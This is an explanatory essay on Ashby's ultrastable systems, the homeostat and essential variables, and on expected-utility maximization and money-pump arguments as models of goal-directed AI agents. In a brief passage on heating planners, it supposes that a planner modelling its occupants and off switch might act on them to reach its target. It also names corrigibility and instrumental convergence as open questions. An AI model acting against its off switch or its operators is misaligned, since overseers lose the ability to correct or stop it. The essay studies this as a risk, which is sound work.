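# Ultrastability and essential variables as a model of goal-directed AI

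## Feedback, goals and three questions about AI agents

W. Ross Ashby (1903–1972) was an English psychiatrist and a pioneer of cybernetics, the study of control and communication in machines and living things. His central problem was to explain how a brain, which he took to be a machine obeying ordinary physical laws, produces behaviour that keeps an animal alive. He proposed a mechanism called ultrastability. An ultrastable system has a few quantities that must stay within limits. When one of them goes outside its limits, the system changes its own internal settings, without any information about which change would help, until it reaches settings that keep the quantities within limits. In 1948 Ashby built a machine, the homeostat, to demonstrate the mechanism, and he set out the theory in *Design for a Brain* (1952).

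Ashby meant the theory for animals. It bears on AI because developers now train AI agents instead of writing out rules for them, and they cannot tell from the training procedure what goals, if any, the finished agent has. Ultrastability is one model of what such goals might be like. In this model, behaviour can look purposeful even though no part of the system has a purpose, and the system succeeds by keeping a quantity within bounds rather than maximising it.

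### Feedback and homeostasis

The household thermostat is the standard example of feedback. A sensor measures the room's temperature, and the thermostat compares the reading with the set point, the single preferred value the occupant has chosen. The furnace runs if the room is too cold and shuts off once the room is slightly too warm. In the example in Pearson's *An Overview and Brief History of Feedback Control*, the outside air stays at 50°F, and the thermostat is set to 55°F until 6 a.m. and to 65°F after that. The furnace heats the house to 65°F and then cycles on and off, so the temperature keeps moving slightly above and below that setting.

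The temperature controls the furnace and the furnace changes the temperature, so cause and effect run in a circle. Engineers call this circle feedback, or negative feedback when the response opposes the deviation that triggered it. Ashby noted that reversing one component of a thermostat will probably produce a runaway, in which a little warmth brings on more heating and the temperature keeps rising. Whether the device is stable depends on how all its parts combine, so it cannot be determined by inspecting any one of them.

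Ashby was willing to call the behaviour of a stable system "goal-seeking", but he meant very little by the phrase. A pendulum pushed to the right develops a force to the left, and vice versa. He remarked that a mediaeval scientist would have concluded that the pendulum seeks the centre. On this usage, nearly anything that returns to where it was has a goal, whereas other accounts of goals require much more.

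Living bodies are full of such circles. The physiologist Walter Cannon gave the name homeostasis to the process by which a body keeps its internal conditions fairly steady while its surroundings change. Ashby's first example was the concentration of glucose in the blood. Below about 0.06 per cent the tissues starve of their chief source of energy, and above about 0.18 per cent other harm follows. Several mechanisms keep the concentration between those figures. Once it drops under roughly 0.07 per cent, adrenaline from the adrenal glands causes the liver to convert its reserves into glucose, and a falling level also sharpens the appetite, so that the animal eats. When the concentration rises too far the pancreas secretes more insulin and the liver takes glucose out of the blood. Muscles and skin take it up too, and past 0.18 per cent the kidneys pass it into the urine. (Physiologists would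 now add the hormone glucagon, which does much of the work of raising a low level.)

In this example, the body has to keep the concentration between a lower and an upper limit, whereas the thermostat has a single set point. The adrenaline response starts at 0.07 per cent, before the concentration falls to the lower limit, so the value that triggers a correction can differ from the value at which damage begins.

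Homeostatic mechanisms also extend outside the body. Sweating cools an animal only if the surrounding air can take up the moisture. A thirsty fish just has to swallow, whereas a thirsty antelope has to search, travel and find a safe way down to the river. Ashby placed all these mechanisms on one continuous scale, which let him treat outward behaviour as a less direct form of homeostasis.

### States, parameters and adaptation

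Ashby needed to distinguish a change in what a system is doing from a change in how it works in order to explain how behaviour improves. He defined a variable as any measurable quantity with a definite value at every instant, and his test was whether a pointer on a dial could show it. A system is a list of variables that the investigator chooses, and its state is their values at a given moment. A quantity left off the list is a parameter.

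If the list for a pendulum contains its angle and angular velocity, the length of its string is a parameter. A pendulum passing through the vertical at 147 degrees per second goes through one sequence of states with a 40 cm string and a different sequence with a 60 cm string. The same holds for every other starting state, so lengthening the string changes the whole set of possible movements, which Ashby called the system's field. A push only moves the pendulum to another state in the same field.

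His medical example illustrates the same point. If a healthy person and a diabetic start with the same blood glucose level and each drink 100 grams of glucose in water, the diabetic's level rises much higher because the two people differ in a parameter, the degree of diabetes.

Stability is a property of the map, so changing a parameter can make a stable system unstable or an unstable one stable. Ashby's theory uses the second possibility. A system's configuration is the current setting of its internal parameters, and a system that behaves badly in one configuration may behave well in another.

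Ashby's account of what counts as behaving well starts from the observation that some of an animal's variables matter far more than others. Cutting a man's hair from four inches to one has no further effect, but he soon dies if his systolic blood pressure falls from 120 mm of mercury to 30. The important variables are also closely linked. If a rat's pulse drops to zero, for example, its breathing soon stops and its body cools to room temperature. Ashby called these the essential variables. He thought an experimenter could find them without any theory of life, by displacing each variable in turn and watching whether the disturbance fades, or grows until the animal has become something very different. He admitted that the test ranks variables only roughly and does not sharply separate the essential ones from the rest.

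Ashby defined behaviour as adaptive if it keeps the essential variables within their limits, without referring to what the animal believes or wants. His usual example was a kitten meeting a fire for the first time. The kitten may paw at the fire as if at a mouse, stalk it, sniff it or walk straight into it. It may also sit so far away that it stays cold, which is not adaptive either, because skin temperature has a lower limit as well as an upper one. The grown cat settles where the heat is moderate, moves closer as the fire burns down, and jumps away if a hot coal falls out.

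Ashby himself questioned his definition of adaptation by asking whether the Roman soldier who killed Archimedes was better adapted than Archimedes. He did not answer directly, claiming only that the definition suits simpler creatures and at least some of what people do. The definition is harder to apply to AI, because an animal's limits are set by what would kill it, and a machine has no equivalent. In his second book, *An Introduction to Cybernetics* (1956), Ashby assumed that outside considerations had already settled which states are acceptable, whether for an organism's survival or for the satisfactory running of an industrial plant. An essential variable is therefore a quantity that must stay within limits for a system to survive or to count as working. For an AI agent, somebody has to define "working" or find the relevant quantities in the agent itself.

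He also warned that people use "adaptation" both for acquiring a mechanism and for using it. Shivering, for example, evolved long before any living animal used it to respond to a drop in temperature. Learning has the same two stages, since a kitten first learns to deal with fires and later, as a cat, uses what it learned. AI agents have a corresponding division between training and use.

### Policy, reward and training

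In reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning that supplies most of the vocabulary for agents, an agent repeatedly observes its situation, acts, and receives feedback. Its policy is the rule that determines its next action from what it has observed, usually by giving each possible action a probability. When the agent runs on a language model, its actions consist mainly of text, and its policy corresponds to the model's internal parameters, according to *Agentic Environment Engineering for Large Language Models* (2026). These parameters, called weights, are numbers that determine how the network responds to any input. They are also parameters in Ashby's sense if the variables are the network's temporary activity and the conversation so far. Changing the weights changes how the agent responds to the same history.

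Reward is a number that scores how well an action turned out. The formal objective is to maximize the return, which is the sum of the rewards still to come, with later ones discounted: G = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …, where 0 ≤ γ < 1. For language models, the score often comes from a separate reward model that evaluates the response, as *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) describes. Maximizing the score need not mean maximizing any quantity in the world. For example, a designer can write a reward that is highest when a room is at 20 degrees and falls off on both sides.

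Training adjusts the policy using data or reward. Mulayim, Pergantis and colleagues (2025), in *Comparative Field Deployment of Model-Based Reinforcement Learning and Model Predictive Control*, ran a trained heating controller for a month in an occupied house in Indiana. The controller began by imitating historical data and then kept adjusting in the house, under a reward that penalised temperature deviations as well as total and peak energy use. It used about 21 per cent less energy than a constant set point would have, with a confidence interval of 3 to 38 per cent, but it kept the house cool enough to cause three reports of discomfort. A learned agent gets its behaviour mainly from training, not from explicit programming. Agents based on language models are learned agents, unlike ordinary thermostats.

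### Three questions and four accounts

Three questions about learned agents are hard to answer from the training procedure alone. The first is when such an agent is goal-directed, rather than merely carrying out habits that happen to have useful results. The second is whether it will be corrigible, meaning disposed to let its operators correct it, modify it or shut it down without resisting. The third is whether it will seek resources and control regardless of its goal. Instrumental convergence is the thesis that agents with very different final goals tend to seek the same means, such as resources and their own continued operation.

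Four accounts of what an agent is lead to different expectations of AI agents. In Ashby's account, an agent is an ultrastable system. Certain states, called critical states, trigger a change in its configuration, and it keeps the first configuration that avoids them. A utility maximizer assigns a number, called utility, to every outcome and chooses the action with the highest expected utility. According to shard theory, a trained agent contains many learned influences on its decisions, called shards, and each becomes active in situations like those in which it was reinforced. In homeostatic reinforcement learning, an agent's drive measures how far its internal state is from its set points, and the agent learns from a reward equal to the reduction in its drive.

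### The target and the process that pursues it

An agent's goal is different from how the agent pursues it, though the two are easily confused. Suppose two heating controllers both have a target of 20 degrees. This goal is bounded, meaning that it can be fully met and that more heat would then add nothing or do harm.

A thermostat responds only to an error that has already appeared. Ashby's example in *An Introduction to Cybernetics* was a heated water bath about to have a cold flask lowered into it. The thermostat gets no information about the flask until the water starts to cool. He contrasted this with a mouse that reaches its hole before the cat's claws reach it, because it reacts to the threat rather than the injury.

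The other controller is a planner. Schilt, Meister and Schuetz (2026), in *Reducing Building Heat Demand Through Intelligent Control*, simulated one for a two-storey house, with a reference temperature of 20°C by day and 18°C at night. Every ten minutes the planner uses a simple model of how the building stores and loses heat to predict the next twelve hours. It picks the sequence of heating powers that minimises the sum of squared deviations from the reference, applies only the first step, then takes a new reading and calculates again. Over six simulated days the typical deviation was 0.30°C. To stay that close to a modest target, the planner several times drew the full 10 kW available, while a version designed to minimise heating power never went above 7.1 kW.

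The thermostat has no representation of the weather, the fuel supply or the person who might turn it off. A planner can take account of whatever its model includes. The planner built by Schilt and colleagues models a building, the weather and very little else, so it is no cause for worry. If its model also covered the occupants and the off switch, the best plan for reaching 20 degrees could involve acting on them, because the target alone does not rule that out.

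Besides reacting or planning, a system can learn gradually through reinforcement, as the controller in the Indiana house did, or reach its target by blind trial. Ashby posed his problem in terms of blind trial, asking what sort of thermostat, assembled at random, could rearrange its own parts until it held the temperature steady.

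## How an ultrastable system works

Ashby added a second feedback circuit to the ordinary one. In a thermostat wired at random, the ordinary circuit may work backwards and heat a room that is already too hot. The second circuit changes the wiring whenever the temperature leaves an acceptable range, and otherwise does nothing.

### The two feedbacks and the cycle

Principia Cybernetica Web's *Ultrastable System* reproduces the definition from the 1960 edition of *Design for a Brain*, which is based on two feedbacks. The fast one connects the environment to what Ashby called the reacting part, and in an animal it runs through the senses and muscles. The other, which is intermittent and much slower, runs from the environment to certain variables and from them to a set of step-mechanisms, which change only when one of the variables goes outside given limits. The step-mechanisms are parameters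 of the reacting part, so each change gives it a new way of reacting. Their combined settings are the system's configuration.

A step-mechanism is any component whose value stays constant for a while and then jumps. A fuse, for example, has low resistance until the current reaches a certain number of amperes, called its critical state, and then its resistance jumps. A system needs few such components, because each one multiplies the number of possible configurations. Ten components with two values each give 1,024 configurations, and twenty give more than a million. Ashby calculated that a man who used ten configurations a second, day and night for seventy years, would need only thirty-five two-valued components to avoid repeating one.

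In lecture slides, Di Paolo (2006) pairs each feedback with a kind of disturbance. Frequent small impulses push the variables about, and the fast feedback corrects them. Occasionally a parameter changes by a step, so the old way of reacting no longer works and the system has to reorganise itself. Di Paolo thinks it is fair to say that the system has learned in the second case.

The cycle is easiest to follow in a system with two variables, whose state is a point on a plane. Suppose the critical states form a closed boundary around part of the plane, and the point starts inside it.

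1. Under the first configuration the point moves outwards until it reaches the boundary. It has met a critical state, so a step-mechanism jumps and a new configuration takes over.
2. The new configuration starts from wherever the point now is. It also carries the point to the boundary, and the configuration changes again.
3. The third configuration has a resting place inside the boundary, and from many starting points it would have led there. From this particular point the path leads outwards, so the system loses this configuration too.
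4. The fourth configuration carries the point back inside, where it comes to rest. The point meets no more critical states, so nothing changes the configuration any further.

The process doesn't compare configurations or record which ones have failed. Gradient descent, the usual method for training neural networks, calculates which small change would reduce the error, but an ultrastable system only switches to a different configuration. As the third step shows, the test is also crude. A configuration only has to work from the system's current state, so the process can discard a good configuration and keep a poor one.

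Ashby conceded that the process may retain some very odd configurations, such as one that is stable along only a single path or one whose resting place is right beside the boundary. He argued that small random disturbances would ordinarily eliminate these. If the resting place is near the boundary, repeated disturbances will soon push the point across it and the configuration will change, whereas a configuration with a resting place near the middle will survive. The retained configurations therefore tend to improve over time, though no part of the system measures the improvement.

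In an animal, the critical states must trigger a change of configuration before the essential variables reach their lethal limits, or the change would come too late. The adrenaline response to falling blood glucose also starts before the level becomes lethal, but it corrects the level without changing any configuration.

Ashby took a living example from the zoologist Herbert Jennings, who had observed how *Stentor*, a single-celled pond animal, reacts to a cloud of carmine particles. At first it carries on as normal. Then it bends to one side, and if the particles keep coming, it briefly reverses the current that brings water to its mouth. If that fails, it contracts into its tube. After contracting repeatedly, it breaks loose and swims off to build a tube somewhere else. Like an ultrastable system, the animal changes its reaction when the current one fails and stops changing once it is clear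 of the particles. However, Jennings reported that the early reactions usually come in the same order, from mild to more drastic. That sequence could equally well be a fixed, evolved programme.

Ashby thought he could show that ultrastability was necessary, not just plausible. If a drug slows a frog's heart at every test on one day and speeds it up at every test on the next, some variable must have stayed constant during each day and jumped overnight. This is a good argument for step-mechanisms, but it does not show that the jumps are blind or that the critical states surround the healthy range. To show that, Ashby also had to assume that the animal adapts by trial and error, with each new trial no better than the last, which is most of what a sceptic would dispute.

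### The homeostat

The homeostat was a physical test of this reasoning. It has four units, each with a pivoted magnet on top, and the four variables are the angles of the magnets from their central positions. A wire on each magnet dips into a trough of water with an electrode at either end. The wire picks up a voltage that depends on the magnet's angle, and this voltage controls the unit's output current. The current passes through coils beside the other magnets and twists those magnets, so each magnet constantly affects all the others.

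Each current passes through a switch that sets its direction and a resistance that sets its strength before it reaches a coil. With some settings, the magnets return to the centre after a push, while with others they run away, swinging outwards faster and faster. When all the settings are fixed by hand, the machine is an ordinary system that is either stable or unstable.

Ashby made the homeostat ultrastable by letting a stepping switch in each unit select the settings. Each switch has 25 positions, so the four together give 25⁴ = 390,625 combinations. He took the values from a published table of random numbers rather than choosing ones that worked. When a magnet swings out to about 45 degrees, its current becomes strong enough to close a relay, and the unit's switch moves to a new position every two or three seconds until the magnet comes back.

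In the simplest run, a single unit fed its output back into itself. Ashby pushed the magnet aside and it returned to the centre. He then reversed the polarity of the connection, so that any deviation produced a force that increased it. The magnet moved past the critical angle, and the switch moved one step to a new setting, which happened to be stable. When he reversed the polarity again, that setting became unstable, and the switch went through three more unstable settings before reaching a stable one.

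These results are close to what chance would give. A single unit is stable whenever its feedback has the right sign, so if the random values are as often positive as negative, about half the positions will make it stable. The average number of trials should then be about two. The runs show that the mechanism works as designed, but they give little evidence of how well it would handle a hard problem.

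In a run with two interacting units, Ashby reversed the effect of unit 1 on unit 2 by hand, and the system became unstable. It recovered after one change of the switch. After a second reversal, it needed three changes. He compared the movements of the magnets before and after the first reversal and found that the switch had reversed the effect of unit 2 on unit 1, which compensated exactly for his change. The machine reached this setting without detecting the reversal, because a setting that did not compensate could not have lasted.

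After finishing the homeostat, Ashby tested it with complications he had not considered while building it. In one test he joined the magnets of two units with a light glass fibre, so that they could only move together. The three units he was using became unstable, and the switches stepped until they reached settings that were stable with the fibre in place. When he removed the fibre, the system became unstable again because its new settings depended on the constraint. This flexibility is the model's main attraction, since nobody had to foresee the fibre or program a response to it. However, the machine adapts to accidents of its surroundings as readily as to lasting features, and it cannot distinguish between them.

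Ashby also trained the homeostat himself. Whenever a push on unit 1 made unit 2 move in the same direction, he punished the machine by forcing the magnet of unit 3 to an extreme position. The homeostat gave the forbidden response in the first two tests, and he punished it both times. In the third test unit 2 moved the opposite way, and it did so again in the next two. In Ashby's terms, to punish a system is to push one of its variables to a critical state. The trainer is then part of the feedback circuit, along with the rest of the environment.

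### An autopilot with its ailerons connected in reverse

Ashby's best-known comparison is between the homeostat and an aeroplane's automatic pilot. An autopilot keeps the aircraft level by moving the ailerons, the hinged surfaces on the wings that control roll. If the plane rolls to the right, the autopilot moves them to roll it back to the left. The homeostat, given a gyroscope to register the roll, could in principle do the same job, though Ashby admitted it was not well suited to the task. In turbulent air, the behaviour of the two would look much the same.

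Now suppose a mechanic connects the ailerons in reverse. After a small disturbance, the autopilot increases the roll until the plane crashes. The homeostat also increases the roll at first, but when the roll reaches a critical state, the homeostat's configuration begins to change. It keeps changing until it reaches a setting that levels the plane, and the homeostat then corrects later disturbances normally.

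The comparison is a little too favorable to the homeostat. The roll has to become large before anything changes, and the aircraft then has to survive every wrong setting before it reaches a right one. At two or three seconds a trial, an aircraft near the ground may not survive. Ashby's point was that the designer of an ultrastable autopilot needs to know less, because it could be connected at random, whereas an ordinary one has to be connected correctly. More generally, making a linear system of a thousand variables stable means adjusting at least a thousand parameters. Ashby estimated that an ultrastable system of the same size needs only about six things specified, including which variables are essential and where the critical states lie. He hoped this would explain how a limited number of genes could produce a brain that copes with situations not specified in any gene.

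Anyone who could observe all the variables of the homeostat, including the positions of its switches, would see a fully determinate system that always does the same thing from the same state. Someone who saw only the magnets would see them follow one regular pattern of behavior, then change to another for no visible reason. Ashby thought this explained why some people described living things as strictly determined and others as capable of spontaneous change.

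### Apparent purpose without a represented goal

The strongest claim for the model is that behaviour can look purposeful without a represented goal or foresight. The homeostat appears to be trying to centre its magnets. It returns them to the centre after a push. If somebody reverses a connection or ties two magnets together, it keeps changing its settings until it can return them again. That persistence under changed conditions is a large part of what people mean by purpose. The homeostat contains no description of the central position and no prediction of what a setting will do. It does not choose between alternatives, because it has only one setting at a time.

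The critical states take the place of a represented goal. Ashby pointed out that moving them changes what the system appears to seek. If they lie at 0 and 5, the system will settle into a configuration that keeps the variable between those values. If they move to 15 and 20, it will go through new configurations until it keeps the variable between 15 and 20.

The goal also depends on the sensor. Suppose an ultrastable system has critical states at 0 and 10, and it responds to an outside quantity *a* through a sensor whose signal is 5*a* − 20. The signal stays between 0 and 10 only if *a* stays between 4 and 6, so the system appears to seek 5. If somebody changes the sensor so that the signal becomes 5*a* + 5, the only change inside the system will be the configuration at which it eventually stops. It will then hold *a* between −1 and 1 and appear to seek 0.

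Ashby gave a more practical version in which a mobile machine looks for bright places. With a red filter over its sensor, it would go to red places and avoid green ones, and with a green filter it would do the reverse. Battle took up the idea of a light-seeking homeostat in *A Mobile Homeostat with Three Degrees of Freedom*. In simulation, the classic design could control a robot that had to stay within range of a single light, and Battle then explored a physical version.

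On this account, a system's apparent goal comes from the position of its triggers and the properties of its sensors, and neither has to match what the system is supposed to protect. In Ashby's examples, the experimenter or natural selection put both in place. Whether a goal that comes from outside is really the system's own is discussed in the comparison with other accounts.

Ashby later made a broader claim, that every isolated system whose present state determines its next one moves towards states of equilibrium, which then resist change. In his notes *W. Ross Ashby, 1903--1972*, Cosma Shalizi calls parts of this an overstatement, because some chaotic systems wander over nearly all their possible states and never settle. He still sees merit in the claim, and would restate the theory in terms of attractors, the sets of states towards which a system tends, which need not be points of rest.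 The argument about purpose does not need the broader claim, only that some available configurations avoid the critical states and that the system reaches one of them in time.

### How the mechanism fails

Ashby devoted a chapter to the faults of the simple ultrastable system. He was trying to copy the brain, not build the best possible machine, so if the model failed where animals fail, he counted that as evidence for it. Those failures still matter to anyone who wants to use the mechanism or predict what it will do.

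If the triggers are in the wrong place relative to the true limits, the system may seek an inappropriate goal, or do nothing while an essential variable approaches a dangerous value. Animals spit out strychnine because it is intensely bitter, but they have no defence against a poison without taste or smell. Ashby also cited a medical report by Boyd and Nie of a seven-year-old girl who could not feel pain. At the age of one she had a fractured and dislocated arm but had not complained. Several times her mother smelled burning flesh and found her leaning against the hot stove. Her body had the same limits as anyone else's, but she lacked the signal that normally makes a child change its behaviour before reaching them.

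An ultrastable system cannot avoid a sudden lethal change, even when its triggers are well placed. Ashby imagined a homeostat connected to a relay that, at one particular state, would release a powerful spring and drag all the magnets away from the centre. The machine would do nothing to avoid that state, because the states leading up to it are no different from safe ones. A stalking cat exploits the same weakness by giving its prey no sign of danger until the last possible moment, and anyone poisoning vermin has to make sure that the first dose kills. Blind trial and error works only if the system can survive its errors and gets some warning that an error has begun.

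The timing of the trials also matters. A system that abandons configurations too quickly may reject a good one before it has had time to bring the variables back from the boundary, while a system that waits too long may let a bad one do serious damage. The homeostat needed a separate device to space out its trials, and Ashby had to choose the interval himself, since the theory does not specify it.

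In all these cases Ashby could point to animals with the same weakness, but he found two ways in which the homeostat was clearly unlike a brain. First, it succeeds all at once, whereas a puppy becomes steadier on its legs day by day. After three failed settings the homeostat is no better off than at the start, and the fourth solves the problem completely. More seriously, the homeostat loses its old adaptation when it finds a new one. If it adapts to one environment and then to another, it has to start over when someone returns it to the first, whereas a child who learns what two times three is does not forget two times two.

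This problem has a partial solution. Ashby reversed one of the homeostat's switches by hand at intervals, so that the machine alternated between two environments. A setting that suited only one of them could not last beyond the next reversal. In his run, the second setting reached was stable in both, and later reversals caused no further changes of setting. One configuration can thus serve several environments, much as a snake's way of moving works both in undergrowth and in water, but finding such a configuration can take a long time.

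### How long a blind search takes

Let *p* be the probability that a new configuration works, with each trial independent of the last, and let *q* = 1 − *p*. The search ends at the first trial with probability *p*, at the second with probability *pq*, at the third with probability *pq*², and so on. The average number of trials is then

*p* + 2*pq* + 3*pq*² + … = 1/*p*.

If one configuration in ten works, the search takes ten trials on average. If the same configuration has to work in *N* environments, and its chance in each is an independent one in ten, its chance of working in all of them is one in 10ᴺ. Ashby assumed that the search takes one second on average for a single environment. At that rate, it takes 100 seconds for three environments and 10¹⁹ seconds, or about 3.2 billion centuries, for twenty.

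He concluded that our brains do not work this way. Assuming independence makes the figures worse than they would often be in practice, because a configuration that works in one environment is more likely than average to work in a similar one. Still, with twenty environments the figures would have to improve enormously, and running the machine faster would hardly help.

Ashby's tests suggested that, even in a single environment, the chance that a system put together at random is stable becomes small as the number of variables grows. He used linear systems, in which each variable changes at a rate equal to a weighted sum of all the variables. He drew the weights, whole numbers between −9 and 9, from a table of random numbers and tested whether small displacements would die away. For two variables, with positive and negative weights equally likely, the chance of stability is about one in four,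 or about three in four if each variable is stable when the other is held still.

A system can be unstable even when all its parts are stable. Ashby gave an example with three variables in which each variable is stable alone and every pair is stable together, but all three together are unstable. An engineer could therefore test every part and every pair of parts without discovering that the whole machine is unstable.

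Ashby wrote that these results "prove little". They came from linear systems with one particular distribution of weights, and he did not suppose that the nervous system was linear. But he thought they justified presuming that a large system is unstable until there is evidence to the contrary. He put the number of nerve cells in the human brain at about ten billion, and a homeostat enlarged to that scale would never become stable if one configuration had to stabilise everything at once.

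### Subsystems that adapt separately

Ashby's remedy was to drop the assumption that every variable affects every other. Suppose a system has *N* variables, and each has a probability *p* of becoming stable in any given second. If all of them must become stable in the same second, the average wait is 1/*p*ᴺ seconds. If they change one at a time, and each stays stable while the next one changes, the average wait is *N*/*p* seconds. If they all change at the same time, and each stays stable once it becomes stable, the wait is shorter still.

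With a thousand variables and a probability of one half, it takes about 3 × 10²⁹¹ centuries for all of them to succeed at once. If they succeed one after another, it takes about 33 minutes, and if they all search in parallel, the last settles after about 11 seconds. (Ashby printed eight minutes and half a second for the last two cases, which does not fit his formulas, but the error does not affect the argument.) A crystal forms in a solution for the same reason. Billions of molecules would never fall into place together by chance, but each can join the crystal separately and stay there.

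A system of completely separate parts would also keep its old adaptations, because a search in one part would not change the others. Something close to this exists in simple animals. The zoologist George Parker fed one side of a sea anemone's mouth bits of meat, alternating with bits of filter paper soaked in meat juice. After eight or ten trials, that side took only the meat. The other side still accepted the paper, as the first side had at first, and had to learn separately to reject it.

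Higher animals need more coordination than that, so Ashby proposed an intermediate arrangement, the multistable system. It consists of many ultrastable subsystems joined by variables that are active at some times and constant at others. While a connecting variable stays constant, no influence can pass through it, so the subsystems on either side are temporarily independent. A learner driver, for example, can practise steering on a straight, empty road as if the gears did not exist. On an ordinary journey, steering and changing gear sometimes interact, such as when the driver has to slow down and change gear before a sharp corner.

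Ashby gave two reasons for expecting such a system to adapt piece by piece. Suppose eight variables could become stable either as one group of eight or as two groups of four. Random trials will stabilise a group of four far more often than all eight, and once one group is stable it stops changing, so only the other four variables have to settle. The system therefore stabilises by the quicker route, although nothing has selected that route.

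He showed a small version of this on the homeostat. He placed bars across two of the water troughs so that unit 1 interacted with unit 2 when its magnet moved one way and with unit 3 when it moved the other way. The first setting was unstable with unit 2, the second was stable only with unit 2, and the third was stable only with unit 3. Another setting failed before the switch reached one that was stable with both. The run also shows the limits of the remedy, because unit 1 needed a single setting that was stable with both neighbours, which is the same kind of search that took billions of centuries with twenty environments. Dividing a system into parts saves time only to the extent that the parts can be settled separately.

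Sharing parts also brings back the problem that new learning can destroy old adaptations. For an adaptation to survive, constant variables have to separate the parts it uses from the settings that new learning changes. Ashby supposed that activity spreads through the brain more or less at random, so unrelated skills could easily come to use the same parts. He saw that each new round of trial and error might then disrupt what the system had already learned, and took some comfort from the fact that people have the same problem. In an experiment by Müller and Pilzecker, people who rested for half an hour after a lesson recalled 56 per cent of it, while those who spent the half hour learning something else recalled 26 per cent.

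Ashby could not settle whether a large multistable system would become coordinated or fall into chaos. His best argument for coordination was an analogy with natural selection, which also tests an arrangement, removes it if it does harm, and replaces it with one that differs at random. Natural selection has produced reflexes that work together, although every new reflex could have interfered with the old ones. The weak point of the analogy is that a species tries out many organisms at once and can survive losing most of them, while an animal has to survive all its own trials. Ashby replied, in effect, that an animal gets far more trials than one might think. An adult who puts the cap on a fountain pen without damaging the nib has already threaded needles, corked bottles and put keys into locks, all of which helped to shape the skill. He admitted that the mathematical study of such systems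 had hardly begun and that he could offer no rigorous proof.

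## The agent as a maximizer of utility

Ashby's homeostat tries one setting at a time and keeps it until it fails, without comparing it with others. A utility maximizer works out what each available action is likely to lead to and takes the one with the highest expected utility. Decision theorists developed this idea as an account of how a rational person should choose. Some researchers in AI alignment, the field concerned with getting AI systems to do what people intend, expect capable AI agents to end up choosing in roughly this way. They argue partly from what happens to agents with inconsistent preferences and partly from how training works.

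### The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem

In the 1940s the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern showed how to get from preferences to utilities. They considered an agent that chooses between lotteries, where a lottery gives each of several outcomes a known probability. Their theorem has four axioms, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) sets out formally. In words, they are:

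- Completeness: given any two lotteries, the agent prefers one of them or is indifferent.
- Transitivity: if B is at least as good as A, and C is at least as good as B, then C is at least as good as A.
- Continuity: if B ranks between A and C, there is some probability *p* at which the agent is indifferent between B for certain and a lottery that gives A with probability *p* and C otherwise.
- Independence: if the agent mixes two lotteries with the same third lottery, in the same proportion, its preference between them stays the same.

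An agent's preferences satisfy all four axioms exactly when there is a way of assigning a number *u*(*o*) to each outcome *o* so that the agent always prefers the lottery with the higher expected utility,

EU = Σ *p*(*o*) *u*(*o*).

An agent's preferences determine its utilities except for the zero point and the size of the unit, which are as arbitrary as the choice between Celsius and Fahrenheit.

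Suppose someone ranks holidays in Amsterdam, Bangkok and Cardiff from worst to best. She is indifferent between Bangkok for certain and a lottery with a 3/4 chance of Cardiff and a 1/4 chance of Amsterdam. If Amsterdam has utility 0 and Cardiff has utility 1, Bangkok must have utility 3/4. These utilities also determine choices she has not yet considered, such as one between two new lotteries. An even chance of Bangkok or Amsterdam has an expected utility of 0.5 × 0.75 = 0.375. A 40 per cent chance of Cardiff, with Amsterdam otherwise, has an expected utility of 0.4, so she should choose it. If she instead assigns 1 to Amsterdam and 5 to Cardiff, Bangkok has utility 4 and the two lotteries have expected utilities of 2.5 and 2.6, so her choice is the same.

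People do not always choose as if they were maximizing expected utility. In an example by the economist Maurice Allais, many people prefer $2,400 for certain to a gamble with a 33 per cent chance of $2,500, a 66 per cent chance of $2,400 and a 1 per cent chance of nothing, but many also prefer a 33 per cent chance of $2,500 to a 34 per cent chance of $2,400. No utility function fits both choices, because the first implies that 0.34*u*(2,400) is greater than 0.33*u*(2,500) + 0.01*u*(0), and the second implies that it is smaller. Completeness is also doubtful, since it is not obvious that a reasonable person must be able to rank two more people learning to read against two more people living to sixty.

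The theorem covers only lotteries with known probabilities. Leonard Savage later proved a similar result for choices where the agent has to rely on its own beliefs, and his axioms yield a probability function as well as a utility function. Both results show that the agent's choices fit a formula, but they don't imply that the agent calculates anything. They also don't restrict which outcomes have high utility.

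### Money pumps

The usual argument that an agent ought to satisfy the axioms is that it could otherwise lose something for nothing. *Money-Pump Arguments* (Gustafsson, 2022) retells an early example set in 1955. A dean has three contracts for a job candidate: A is a full professorship at $5,000, B is an associate professorship at $5,500, and C is an assistant professorship at $6,000. The candidate prefers A to B and B to C, because in each case the better title means only a slightly lower salary. But she prefers C to A, because the difference in salary between those two is large. She starts with A. She pays the dean $20 to swap A for C, another $20 to swap C for B, and another $20 to swap B for A. She then has her original contract back and is $60 poorer, and the dean can repeat the trades.

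A candidate who knew the dean's plan could avoid this. She would see that if she accepted B she would go on to pay for A, and she prefers C to A with less money. So she would stop at C. Gustafsson therefore turns to a different arrangement, the Upfront Money Pump, which works even on someone who knows everything in advance. Applied to the three contracts, it goes like this:

1. The candidate holds A. The dean first offers to let her keep it for $20, which would end the meeting.
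2. If she refuses, he offers to swap A for B, which would also end the meeting.
3. If she refuses again, he offers to swap A for C. If she turns that down as well, she keeps A for nothing.

She reasons backwards from the third offer, where she would take C. Refusing the second offer therefore means getting C, and since she prefers B to C, she would accept the second offer. Refusing the first offer therefore means getting B, so she pays $20 as long as she would still prefer A to B after paying. She has bought a contract she could have kept for free by refusing every offer.

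Gustafsson finds convincing arguments of this type for completeness, transitivity and independence, but only something close to one for continuity. The candidate might escape by insisting that "A after paying for it needlessly" is a different outcome from "A with $20 less", and that she ranks it below B. Gustafsson answers that if any difference in circumstances can make a new outcome, no series of choices could break an axiom. He would treat two outcomes as the same whenever rationality requires indifference between them. That seems right for a job candidate, but it requires a judgement about what it is reasonable to care about, which the axioms do not supply. The same difficulty is more serious with AI.

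### Why trained agents might become maximizers

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the dangers of advanced AI, is the best-known proponent of the argument about AI, although Bales notes in *Will AI Avoid Exploitation* that Yudkowsky's own views are more nuanced than the simple version. Rohin Shah (2018) sets out that version in *Coherence arguments do not entail goal-directed behavior* before attacking it. According to the simple version, if people could spot an exploitable inconsistency in an agent much more intelligent than they are, the agent could spot it too and would normally fix it. Such an agent should therefore look to people like an expected utility maximizer.

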